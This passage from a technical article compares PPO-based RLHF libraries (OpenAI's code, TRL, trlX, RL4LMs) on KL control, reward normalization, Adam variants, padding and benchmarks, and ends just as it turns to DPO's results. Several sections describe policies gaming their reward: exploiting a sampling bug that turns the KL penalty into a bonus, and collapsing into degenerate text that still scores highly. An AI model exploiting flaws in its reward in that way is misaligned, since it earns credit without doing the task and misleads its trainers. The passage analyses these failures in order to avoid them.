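TRL's KL horizon of 10,000 is the clearest sign that von Werra also used the released code. The controller in the paper has no horizon, but the one in the code does, with the same value as TRL's. TRL's value clip and value-loss weight probably also came from the code. A later Hugging Face README links to both the paper and the code as the model for TRL's PPO.

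trlX's settings are harder to trace. Its four passes, discount of 1 and λ of 0.95 match both the appendix of OpenAI's 2020 paper and TRL's notebook, so either could be the source. Its KL target of 6 probably came from the 2019 code through TRL, because the 2020 appendix doesn't mention a target.

### How the KL controller works

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same KL coefficient but different random seeds sometimes drifted by quite different amounts, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they chose a target for the drift and let an adaptive KL controller adjust the coefficient. After each batch, the controller measures how far the drift is from the target, as a fraction of the target:

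$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)$$

It then updates the coefficient. In OpenAI's code, the rule is

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\left(1 + e_t\,\frac{n}{H}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of responses in the batch and $H$ is the horizon. A longer horizon makes the controller slower.

With TRL's target of 6, horizon of 10,000 and batch of 256, $n/H$ is 0.0256:

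| Observed KL | Error before clipping | Error after clipping | β is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.99488 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00256 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.00512 |
| 60 | 9 | 0.2 | 1.00512 |

Because of the clip, the controller responds to a drift of 60 no more strongly than to a drift of 12. If the drift stays at 12, doubling the coefficient takes

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.00512} \approx 136 \text{ batches}$$

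or about 35,000 responses. TRL's 2020 run had only 100 batches. Over that many, a coefficient of 0.2 can rise to 0.33 at most or fall to 0.12, so the starting value matters much more than the target. This explains the notebook's advice to train longer or start with a higher coefficient if the drift is too large.

The 2019 paper uses a constant, $K_\beta = 0.1$, where the code uses $n/H$. With OpenAI's batch of 1,024, $n/H$ is 0.1024, so the two nearly agree. The coefficient can then change by about 2% per batch and double in about 35 batches. TRL's controller is equally fast per response but only a quarter as fast per batch. The bigger difference is the length of the run. OpenAI trained on two million continuations, or about 1,950 batches, which is enough for more than 50 doublings, so the controller could correct almost any starting value. TRL's runs were much shorter and gave its controller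 little time to act.

The target of 6 also allows more drift per token in TRL, because it applies to the total drift over a response and TRL's responses were shorter. OpenAI's style responses had 24 tokens, so a target of 6 allows an average of 0.25 nats per token. TRL's 2020 responses had 15 tokens, which allows 0.4. The closest match to TRL's experiment is OpenAI's 124M model with a classifier reward, and for that model's learning curves OpenAI used a target of 8, or about 0.33 nats per token.

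RL4LMs has a KL target of 0.2, but it is unclear from the README whether this applies to each token or to a whole summary. Per token is more plausible, because RL4LMs treats each token as a step and a target of 0.2 for the whole summary would hardly let the policy change. With a per-token target, a summary of 50 to 100 tokens could drift by 10 to 20 nats.

### Why a smaller KL coefficient isn't always weaker

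The KL coefficients in the table range from 0.001 to 0.2, but the penalty's strength also depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a library divides its rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ before subtracting the penalty:

$$\frac{r}{\sigma} - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(r - \beta\sigma\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Multiplying the whole expression by a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so dividing the reward by $\sigma$ has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL coefficient by $\sigma$.

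This kind of rescaling is called normalization. OpenAI's 2019 reward model used a simple version, $r' = gr + b$, with $g$ and $b$ chosen so that scores on the starting model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the raw scores had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, $g$ would be 0.5 and $b$ would be −1.5. OpenAI therefore applied its coefficient of 0.15 to rewards with a known spread.

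TRL uses the classifier's raw logit. If those logits had a standard deviation of 2, TRL's penalty coefficient of 0.2 would be equivalent to 0.1 on OpenAI's scale, so its penalty would be weaker than OpenAI's even though its coefficient is larger.

RL4LMs needs a very small KL coefficient because its ROUGE rewards lie between 0 and 1. At 0.001, a KL divergence of 10 nats lowers the reward by 0.01. OpenAI's 2020 coefficient of 0.05 would lower it by 0.5, more than the pretrained T5's ROUGE-1 score of 0.372.

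trlX's coefficient of 0.005 is a tenth of OpenAI's 2020 value. Havrilla and colleagues divide rewards by a running standard deviation, an estimate that the library keeps updating as new outputs arrive. If they do this before subtracting the penalty, the raw rewards would need a standard deviation of 10 for trlX's penalty to be as strong as OpenAI's. Reward-model scores rarely spread that widely, so trlX's penalty was probably much weaker. The frozen layers may have compensated for some of this, since they also limit how far the policy can move.

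### Subtracting the mean

Havrilla and colleagues emphasize that they don't subtract the running mean from the rewards. According to Huang, Liu and von Werra, OpenAI's 2019 code subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and then adds the mean back. It applies this step, named whitening in the code, to the per-token rewards after including the KL penalty, so the balance between reward and penalty doesn't change.

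Here is a response of four tokens that earns a reward of 4 at the end, ignoring the KL penalty. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.73:

| Method | Each of the first three tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0 | 4 |
| Subtract the mean and divide | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| OpenAI's whitening | 0.42 | 2.73 |
| Divide only | 0 | 2.31 |

OpenAI's method moves part of the final reward to earlier tokens. This made little difference in the style tasks, because every response had the same length and so received the same total shift. In summarization, where lengths vary, a small bonus on each token would favor longer summaries. Dividing rewards without shifting them keeps a reward of zero at zero, so it doesn't create this bonus. Havrilla and colleagues don't give this as their reason, and they normalize using a standard deviation estimated over many outputs, whereas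 this example uses a single response.

OpenAI's 2019 code and trlX also normalize the advantages, this time subtracting the mean. If three tokens have advantages of 1, 2 and 3, the normalized values are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. All three tokens did better than the value head predicted, but PPO makes the first one less likely because its advantage is below the mean. Normalization keeps the advantages on a similar scale from batch to batch, even when the rewards grow during training.

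### Clipping the value head

PPO limits changes to the policy's probabilities, and the 2019 code puts a similar limit on the value head's predictions. Let $V$ be the current prediction, $V_{\text{old}}$ the prediction when the policy wrote the response, and $G$ the reward estimate that the value head should learn to predict. A common version of the loss is

$$L_V = \max\Big((V-G)^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon)-G\big)^2\Big)$$

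Suppose the old prediction was 1, the target is 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Raising the prediction from 1 to 1.2 reduces the loss from 1 to 0.64. Raising it further to 1.5 leaves the loss at 0.64, so this batch provides no gradient to push the prediction beyond 1.2.

The value clip depends on the reward's scale, unlike the policy clip, which limits a ratio. TRL lets the value estimate change by up to 0.2 per batch, in units of the classifier's logit. If the value head starts at 0 and the policy's typical reward is 2.5, it needs roughly a dozen batches to catch up. That delay doesn't matter in a run of 2,000 batches, but it's a noticeable part of a run of 100.

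TRL multiplies the value loss by 0.1 before adding it to the policy loss. This small weight limits how much learning to predict rewards interferes with the layers that generate text. OpenAI's 2020 work and RL4LMs avoid this interference by using separate value networks. In trlX, the policy, value function and reference model can share frozen layers, which value training can't change.

### How the policy picks its words

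The sampling temperature controls how evenly a model spreads probability across tokens. OpenAI's style tasks used a temperature of 0.7, which means dividing the logits by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities. If one token has a probability of 90% and the only alternative has 10%, this lowers the alternative to about 4%. OpenAI also applied this temperature to the starting model, so the KL penalty compared two models at the same temperature.

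TRL's notebook doesn't set a temperature, so the usual default of 1 applies, and unlikely words appear more often than in OpenAI's runs. This and the small model may partly explain the rough text in some of TRL's published samples.

OpenAI also made its continuations end with a complete sentence. Its code cut the text at a period between tokens 16 and 24 and gave a fixed reward of −1 if there wasn't one. TRL's preset response length makes the task easier, since the policy doesn't have to produce a sentence ending.

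Some samplers also restrict which tokens can be chosen. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling uses the same rule as NLPO's mask. OpenAI's 2019 code and TRL use neither. The RL4LMs example keeps the top 50 tokens during training and forces summaries to be at least 50 tokens long. Von Werra switched off these kinds of restriction in TRL.

For evaluation, the same RL4LMs example removes the top-50 limit and uses a temperature of 0.7, even though Ramamurthy and colleagues warn in their paper against sampling differently in training and evaluation.

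Dropout creates another mismatch. It disables a different random part of the network on each pass, so the same token can get a probability of 20% when the policy generates it and 25% when PPO scores it again. The ratio would be 1.25, above the clipping limit of 1.2, before any update. OpenAI turned dropout off for policy training in 2019, and TRL's notebook doesn't mention dropout.

### Settings changed to save memory

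Some of the changes were made for practical reasons, not because of a view about how PPO should work. Havrilla and colleagues froze layers mainly to save memory, and they say freezing can cut memory use by nearly half for their larger models. trlX also supports LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, LoRA trained only 0.03% as many parameters as the full model has and cut memory use to a third.

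Other memory savings leave the training result almost unchanged. TRL's notebook has a separate setting that splits a batch of 256 into groups of 16 for generating text and computing probabilities. This takes a little longer, but PPO still learns from the full batch of 256. Gradient accumulation processes a batch in small pieces and adds up their gradients before each update. OpenAI's 2019 code lacked this feature and split its large batches across eight GPUs instead, which is why Huang, Liu and von Werra couldn't run it on one GPU.

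CarperAI recommends that trlX users who run out of memory start with the lowest settings and raise them later. These include a batch size of one per GPU, no trainable transformer layers and a maximum length of 128 tokens. They are useful for checking that the code runs, but a summarization experiment with them would be very different from OpenAI's. Reddit posts in the dataset can be up to 512 tokens long, so trlX would cut many of them short. A batch size of one on a single GPU, without gradient accumulation, is also far below the minimum of 128 that Havrilla and colleagues recommend for stable training.

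### The trlX paper contradicts itself

Anyone who tries to repeat the trlX summarization runs from the paper alone will have to guess at several settings, because the main text and the appendix disagree:

| Setting | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| KL control | Constant (dialogue) | Target of 6 |
| Layers in PPO | 8 unfrozen | 8 frozen |
| SFT learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ (summaries), 5 × 10⁻⁵ (dialogue) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
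| Reward-model batch size | 32 (summaries) | 64 |
| PPO batch size | 128 (dialogue) | 256 |
| Benefit of reward scaling | Significant | Small |

The appendix seems to mislabel which layers were frozen, since CarperAI's earlier GPT-J example trained the top eight and froze the rest. In a 32-layer model such as Pythia 6.9B, that changes the number of trained layers from eight to 24. The appendix's SFT learning rate matches the one for the dialogue experiment, so Havrilla and colleagues probably used 1 × 10⁻⁵ for summaries, as the text says.

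This affects one of their recommendations. They describe the PPO learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ as an order of magnitude below the SFT rate. That's true for dialogue, but for summaries the PPO rate is half the SFT rate. OpenAI's 2020 PPO rates were about a quarter of its SFT rates at both model sizes.

The KL coefficient is harder to resolve, because it is 0.005 for both summaries and dialogue in the main text but 0.01 in the appendix. According to the appendix, the coefficient "can be relaxed" for dialogue but is important for summaries, which suggests that the two tasks used different values. These may have been 0.01 for summaries and 0.005 for dialogue, but then the main text is wrong about summaries. CarperAI's configuration files are a better guide than either, provided they date from the same runs as the paper.

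## Which of these differences change the result?

Few of the differences between the libraries have been tested by changing one setting, keeping the others fixed and repeating the run with several random seeds. Several seeds are needed because the seed affects the order of the prompts and the words the policy samples, so two runs with identical settings can end differently. For some differences, the only evidence is a derivation, one observed failure or a developer's advice.

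### Four seeds, two failures

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much results can vary under the same settings. Every run used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, but two of the four 1B policies drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. Both earned a higher total reward, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One policy had learned to leave out the spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

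At a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalty for a drift of 85 nats is 4.25 points, so the reward model must have scored this text very highly. The reward model was probably part of the problem. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of summary pairs, which is worse than guessing. Agreement was 73% at 2.8B and 77% at 6.9B. Each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. In trlX's experiments, even the 440M policy trained against a 6B reward model, which may have prevented this kind of failure.

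Anyone who compared two settings at 1B with one run each could easily mistake a bad seed for a bad setting.

Huang, Liu and von Werra left summarization out of their 2023 reproduction because training was slow and brittle, so the project includes no comparison on that task. One run took almost four days on a machine that cost about $31 an hour, or nearly $3,000 in total. The reward rose, but the policy didn't learn to copy whole sentences as OpenAI's 2019 policy had, and its samples looked overfitted.

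### When the KL penalty becomes a bonus

The KL penalty is based on the log ratio of policy to reference probability, which can be negative for a single token. In one of Huang, Liu and von Werra's examples, the three tokens of a response have log ratios of −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64, which add up to about 0.26. If the policy samples from its own probabilities, the average total over many responses can fall below zero only because of sampling noise.

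That guarantee disappears if the text comes from some other distribution $q$, such as the policy's probabilities after a filter has removed some tokens. The average is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

which is negative whenever $q$ is closer to the reference model than to the policy. The penalty then becomes a bonus.

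Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens:

| Token | Reference model | Policy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 |

With ordinary sampling, the average is 0.6 × (−0.41) + 0.4 × 1.39 ≈ 0.31, so the policy is penalized for its drift. If the generator instead keeps only the most likely token (top-k sampling with $k = 1$), it writes "good" every time, and the estimate is −0.41. At a coefficient of 0.2, the policy gains 0.08 per token, or about 1.2 over a 15-token response. It gets this bonus just by becoming less confident, since the text is exactly what the reference model would have produced under the same filter.

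In this example, the policy has to keep "good" the more likely of the two tokens, which limits the bonus to about 0.12 per token. A minimum length, the loophole that von Werra closed in the movie-review notebook, has no such limit. Replace "bad" with a blocked end-of-text token that has 99% of the policy's probability. "Good" has only 1%, but the generator has to pick it anyway. The log ratio is

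$$\ln\frac{0.01}{0.90} \approx -4.5$$

and the bonus is 0.9 per token. It grows further as the policy moves more probability to the blocked token.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns TRL users about both cases and points out that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the task. But it describes the minimum-length case backwards, with the policy giving the end-of-text token a very low probability and the other tokens very high ones. That would make the log ratios positive and penalize the policy.

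Its advice is still sound:

- turn on sampling and switch off top-k and top-p filtering;
- set the minimum length to −1, so that the generator never blocks the end-of-text token;
- limit length with a maximum number of new tokens (32 in its example);
- try to keep the KL divergence between 0 and 10.

An older PPO example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses the same sampling settings. Hugging Face says these settings usually avoid the problem but doesn't offer a controlled comparison. Other evidence is anecdotal and includes von Werra's own experience and *Unstable PPO training*, a Hugging Face forum post in which a user describes highly negative KL values with a question-answering reward.

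TRL's adaptive controller doesn't reliably fix this. It treats a negative estimate as too little drift and lowers the KL coefficient by about half a percent per batch. This slowly shrinks the bonus, but it also weakens the penalty on real drift.

RL4LMs could have the same problem, because its news-summary example samples only from the 50 most likely tokens and forces each summary to be at least 50 tokens long. If the library scores that text with unfiltered probabilities, an average log ratio of −2 over 50 tokens would add 0.1 to the reward at the example's penalty coefficient of 0.001. That is large compared with the untrained T5's ROUGE-1 score of 0.37. NLPO's mask also limits which tokens the policy can choose, so NLPO would have the same bug if the penalty ignored the mask.

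Sampling temperature can cause a related mismatch. OpenAI's 2019 code uses a temperature of 0.7 both when sampling and when computing log-probabilities. When Huang, Liu and von Werra left the temperature out of the log-probabilities in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. They give no figures. At TRL's temperature of 1, the omission makes no difference.

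### PyTorch's Adam takes larger early steps

TRL copied OpenAI's learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, but moving from TensorFlow to PyTorch changed what that number does. Both frameworks offer Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, $m_t$, and of its square, $v_t$. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. A small constant, which both frameworks call epsilon, keeps the divisor from getting too close to zero. Writing it as $c$, to avoid confusion with PPO's clip range, the two updates are

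$$\text{PyTorch:}\quad \alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-b^t}}{\sqrt{v_t} + c\,\sqrt{1-b^t}} \qquad\qquad \text{TensorFlow:}\quad \alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-b^t}}{\sqrt{v_t} + c}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_t$ is the average gradient after correcting for its start at zero, $t$ is the number of updates so far and $b$ is usually 0.999. The only difference is the factor next to $c$ in PyTorch's version. At the first update, that factor is about 0.03, so PyTorch's constant is effectively 32 times smaller. By update 100 it is about three times smaller, and by update 1,000 the two are close.

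The effect depends on the size of the gradient. With $c = 10^{-5}$, the first update moves a weight by the following fraction of the learning rate:

| Gradient | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.909 | 0.240 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.500 | 0.031 |

Weights with large gradients move almost equally far in both frameworks, but a weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁵ moves 16 times as far in PyTorch.

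Huang, Liu and von Werra isolated this difference well. They recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's original program and trained on the same data in PyTorch, once with PyTorch's Adam and once with their own version that follows TensorFlow's formula. Here is how far the policy had moved from its starting point after the first two epochs:

| | OpenAI's program | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
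|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped by PPO | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the KL divergence was about six times as large as with TensorFlow's, and PPO clipped more than four times as often. Restoring TensorFlow's formula removed nearly all of the difference (last column).

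In complete runs, both versions of Adam performed about equally well with the small GPT-2, but with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's version produced much larger spikes in reward and KL divergence, especially on the sentiment task. In one seed, the KL divergence reached 17.5, nearly three times the target of 6. The authors take this as a sign of over-optimization, which is plausible, but they had no human judges to confirm it.

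TRL's movie-review run used the small GPT-2, so using PyTorch's version of Adam probably made little difference to its result. trlX also runs in PyTorch, but it trains models of up to 20 billion parameters, where the effect could be larger than in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Its lower PPO learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would offset some of this. Huang, Liu and von Werra's experiment didn't include models larger than GPT-2 XL, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in them.

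They also suggest that large early steps might cause negative KL estimates by increasing the penalty, which pushes the policy harder to reduce it. This can't be the full explanation, because with ordinary sampling the estimate doesn't stay negative on average. Large steps may, however, lead a policy to exploit a bug in text generation sooner.

PyTorch and TensorFlow also estimate variance differently, but this turned out to be harmless. By default, PyTorch divides by $n - 1$ and TensorFlow divides by $n$. For nine rewards, this changes the standard deviation by about 6%, but OpenAI's style runs had 24,576 tokens in a batch, so the change is about 0.002%.

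### Padding and position

GPT-2 uses each token's position in the text, so its next-token probabilities change if the code counts padding tokens before a prompt. With two padding tokens, for example, the first real token gets the third position.

When Huang, Liu and von Werra compared logits, the PyTorch model with left padding and corrected positions matched OpenAI's program almost to the last printed digit. But the correction belongs only in the scoring step, because the Transformers library already adjusts the positions when it generates text. According to a comment in their code, "generation collapsed" when they also passed in the positions during generation. A program with wrong positions in only one of the two steps would score text with different probabilities from those that produced it, as with filtered sampling.

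Von Werra's 2020 run was safe from this mistake, because every prompt had five tokens and every response had 15.

The padding side hardly matters if the positions are right. Huang and colleagues padded prompts on the left for PPO, although they had trained the reward model with padding on the right. The 6.9B reward model's average score changed by 0.0005, compared with a standard deviation of about 1.9 in its scores.

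### The end-of-text token

GPT-2 has no padding token, so developers often use its end-of-text token for padding. Huang and colleagues advise against this. The code ignores padding during supervised training, and if it can't tell padding from the token that ends the summary, it ignores both and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues say such models often keep writing, but they don't report an experiment comparing this choice with using a separate padding token.

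Hugging Face recommends this substitution for text generation, where it is harmless if generation only requires padding after a finished response. The two recommendations are compatible as long as supervised training still includes the real end-of-text token.

Ending the summary properly also determines where the program reads the reward. Huang and colleagues train their reward model only on its score at the end-of-text token, so its scores at other positions don't measure anything. They print the scores for one summary that ends with "leave me alone?":

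| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| leave | −4.63 |
| me | −3.93 |
| alone | −1.83 |
| ? | 0.24 |
| End of text | 0.65 |

If the program read the score at "alone", the summary's score would be about 2.5 points lower, a drop of 1.5 standard deviations of this model's scores. CarperAI's reward model is probably less sensitive to this mistake, because its loss also trains the scores at earlier positions. Each method works if the program reads the score at a position that the loss trained.

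A summary that reaches the length limit without ending has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave these summaries a fixed score of −1, and they suspect that OpenAI did the same in 2020. They argue that the rule also encourages the policy to be concise, but they didn't test its effect separately.

A reward of −1 for an unfinished summary is a punishment only if a finished one would have scored higher. The 6.9B reward model gave two printed summaries from the 1B SFT model scores of −3.4 and −4.0, so a policy that wrote like this would get a higher reward by never finishing. The recommended setting in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* instead subtracts a fixed amount from the unfinished text's own score, but that score still comes from a position where the reward model may have had no training.

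### Starting the value network

OpenAI's 2019 code sets the value head's weights to zero, so the head initially predicts a reward of zero at every token. Huang and colleagues follow OpenAI's 2020 work and initialize the value model from the reward model, whereas RL4LMs initializes it from the language model.

Starting from the reward model may help because that network has already been trained to score summaries. Huang and colleagues say it can greatly improve the first updates, but they cite earlier work for this and don't compare starting points themselves.

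In the printed scores, the reward model gives −4.87 at the first token of the summary above, although the final score is 0.65. A value network that starts from this model therefore begins with a prediction about 5.5 points too low. The value clip limits each batch's correction to about 0.2, so fixing the error would take roughly 28 batches, a small part of a run of about 1,950. Because the first predictions are poor, any lasting benefit of starting from the reward model must come from what the network has already learned about summaries.

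Huang and colleagues also disabled dropout at every stage without running a comparison, though Ramamurthy and colleagues' failed runs support the choice.

### Why whitening makes summaries shorter

Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening, OpenAI's method of rescaling the per-token rewards while keeping their mean. With whitening, policies wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, policies with and without whitening performed about equally well.

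They don't explain why the summaries got shorter, but the formula suggests a reason. If the rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, whitening turns a reward of zero into

$$\frac{0 - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

Take a summary of 30 tokens with a final score of 3 and no KL penalty. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.54, so each of the first 29 tokens gets

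$$0.1 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{0.54}\right) \approx -0.09$$

Every extra token now gets a small penalty, which favors short summaries as long as the padding after the end isn't penalized equally. When the standard deviation is above 1, as in a four-token response with a final score of 4, each early token gets a bonus instead. Real programs whiten a whole batch together, but the same formula determines whether these tokens get a penalty or a bonus.

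GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred the PPO policies' summaries more often when they were longer. The researchers can't tell whether the longer summaries were better or the judge was biased toward length. PPO beat the SFT model at every summary length, so length doesn't account for all of its advantage.

trlX's reward scaling avoids this charge on length because it doesn't shift the rewards.

### How much of the model has to train?

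Havrilla and colleagues trained models from 125 million to 20 billion parameters on a sentiment task for 6,000 steps, freezing different shares of each model's layers. At every size, they could freeze about half the layers and still reach the maximum reward. Training only the last two layers lowered the reward, especially in the larger models. They speculate that large models learn most task-specific features in their middle layers.

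This doesn't justify the setting in their own summarization runs. If they trained eight of the 6.9B model's 32 layers, as the main text says, they froze three quarters of them. Summarization is also harder than producing positive text, so it may need more trainable layers. Their summarization policy still won more than 70% of comparisons with the SFT model, so freezing didn't prevent PPO from working. But they don't report a summarization run with every layer trainable, so we can't tell whether freezing made the results worse.

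They say that on harder tasks, freezing part of the model reduced the policy's drift and sometimes removed the need for a KL penalty. In some cases, a partly frozen model earned a higher reward than a fully trainable one. They give no figures for these claims, and a higher reward could also mean more reward hacking.

LoRA reached the maximum reward on the sentiment task even at its smallest size (rank 1). The paper also compares LoRA with full training for ILQL on a dialogue task:

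| Model | Best reward, full training | Best reward, LoRA | Training time, full and LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | −1.77 | −1.68 | 286 and 58 minutes |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | −1.88 | −1.89 | 156 and 28 minutes |

The rewards are nearly the same, and the 20B run with LoRA used half as many GPUs. But ILQL learns from existing text, so the comparison doesn't show that PPO would behave the same way. The researchers also changed the learning rate for LoRA.

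Havrilla and colleagues have much weaker evidence on batch size. They call a large batch crucial for PPO, but they don't publish runs that differ only in batch size. Their recommended minimum of 128 makes sense, since going from 32 samples to 128 halves the random error in an average. But if the number of prompts is fixed, a larger batch also means fewer updates, which they say reduces overfitting to the reward model. A test would have to separate these two effects. Their layer-freezing experiment used a batch of only 32, which was apparently enough for the sentiment task.

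They publish no comparison for reward scaling either, so the paper's conflicting descriptions of its benefit can't be resolved.

The starting model made a clearer difference. In the dialogue experiments, skipping supervised training before PPO was feasible only for the 6B and 20B models, which fits the RL4LMs results for weak starting models. Havrilla and colleagues also found that starting a reward model from an SFT model raised its test accuracy by up to 2%. TRL's reward-model example started from plain GPT-2, so it may have lost a little accuracy.

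### A benchmark with 3,500 runs

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran a far larger search. They used more than 3,500 training runs to compare PPO with over a dozen alternatives. (The abstract says seventeen algorithms, the introduction says sixteen, and the table of win rates has eighteen.) The policy was always a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and there were three tasks:

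- Reddit summaries with a learned reward model;
- Reddit summaries with a reward based on ROUGE and length;
- helpful and harmless dialogue with a learned reward model.

For PPO, they tried three learning rates, three KL weights and three sampling temperatures. These were the best combinations:

| Task | Learning rate | KL weight | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, learned reward | 10⁻⁶ | 0.10 | 2 |
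| Summaries, ROUGE and length | 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 2 |
| Dialogue, learned reward | 10⁻⁷ | 0.10 | 1 |

The lowest PPO learning rate in the search gave the best results on two of the three tasks, so an even lower one might have done better. TRL's 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ is above the highest value in the search, and trlX's 5 × 10⁻⁶ is at least five times the best one. This is a reason to try lower rates, but it doesn't show that the older libraries' rates were poor choices, because the models and the rest of the training setup also differ.

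The strongest KL weight, 0.3, was never the best setting for PPO. Spangher and colleagues suggest that a policy needs either small updates or a strong tie to the SFT model, and that using both can constrain it too much. They also say that the best runs tended to use the lowest temperatures, but PPO's best temperature was the highest available on both summarization tasks.

Even after this search, PPO did only moderately well. On Reddit summaries, it beat the SFT model 54% of the time with a 2B judge and 58% with a 7B judge. On dialogue, the corresponding figures were 57% and 59%. REINFORCE with a baseline, a simpler algorithm without PPO's clipping, won 69% of the time on both tasks with the 7B judge. GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value network, won 75% on summaries and 68% on dialogue.

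These win rates come from 200 prompts, so PPO's 58% has a margin of error of about seven points. The authors also estimate that the judge is right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a policy that truly won a share $p$ of comparisons would have an expected measured win rate of

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

A measured win rate of 58% would then mean a true win rate of 70%, about what trlX's human annotators found for PPO at 6B and 20B. But under the same formula, the expected measured win rate can't exceed 70%, and GRPO scored 75%. Either GRPO's score was high by chance or the judge's mistakes favored some kinds of summary, so the agreement with trlX may be a coincidence.

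A high reward did not guarantee good text in these runs either. The failures that Spangher and colleagues print include a summary that is only the fragment "increa" repeated over a hundred times. They warn that policies that collapsed into repetition sometimes earned artificially high rewards.

The benchmark covers the settings that users usually tune, but for PPO it doesn't vary the version of Adam, the handling of the end-of-text token, the starting point of the value network or the number of frozen layers. It also doesn't compare an adaptive KL controller with a fixed coefficient. Developers have moved towards fixed coefficients. According to Nathan Lambert's course slides, a later rewrite of TRL removed its adaptive controller, and open-instruct, another open training library, uses a constant 0.05. A GRPO recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets the coefficient to 0.001, copying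 the published settings of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. These choices show what developers now prefer, but not how a fixed coefficient would have changed a Reddit summarization run in the older libraries.

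## What did later research and software take over from these libraries?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, a method that does not use PPO, and tested it with models and code from the open libraries. The paper also used the libraries' two example tasks, movie-review sentiment and Reddit summaries.

DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of outputs that people have compared, with no reward model and no text generation during training. For each pair, it widens the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected output, measured relative to the reference model, by minimizing

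$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is OpenAI's reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward. The substitution works because Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the ideal policy can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

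The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two outputs for the same prompt, but it does not cancel in PPO. Rafailov and colleagues point out that subtracting the score of a human-written answer, as trlX did with its reference summaries, amounts to estimating this term from a single sample.

### What DPO borrowed

| | Movie reviews | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
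|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on IMDB | CarperAI's GPT-J SFT model | Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned on chosen answers |
| Comparisons | Made by a sentiment classifier | OpenAI's, from 2020 | Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset |
| PPO opponent | An off-the-shelf version and a modified one | A policy trained from the same GPT-J model | A 6B policy from trlX's examples |
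| Judge | The same classifier | GPT-4 and people | GPT-4 |

It is unclear which library supplied the off-the-shelf PPO. Rafailov and colleagues cite trlX 0.6.0 in the main text, but in the appendix they call the PPO run "TRL" and say it used TRL's hyperparameters. The citation may explain the mix-up, since its list of trlX contributors begins with von Werra, who started TRL.

Their modified version normalizes the rewards, tunes the settings further and raises the batch size to 1,024, the size OpenAI used for its 2019 style tasks. They made the same changes when training PPO with a reward model. For summaries, the paper identifies CarperAI's SFT model as the starting point but doesn't say that CarperAI also trained the PPO policy.

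### DPO's results

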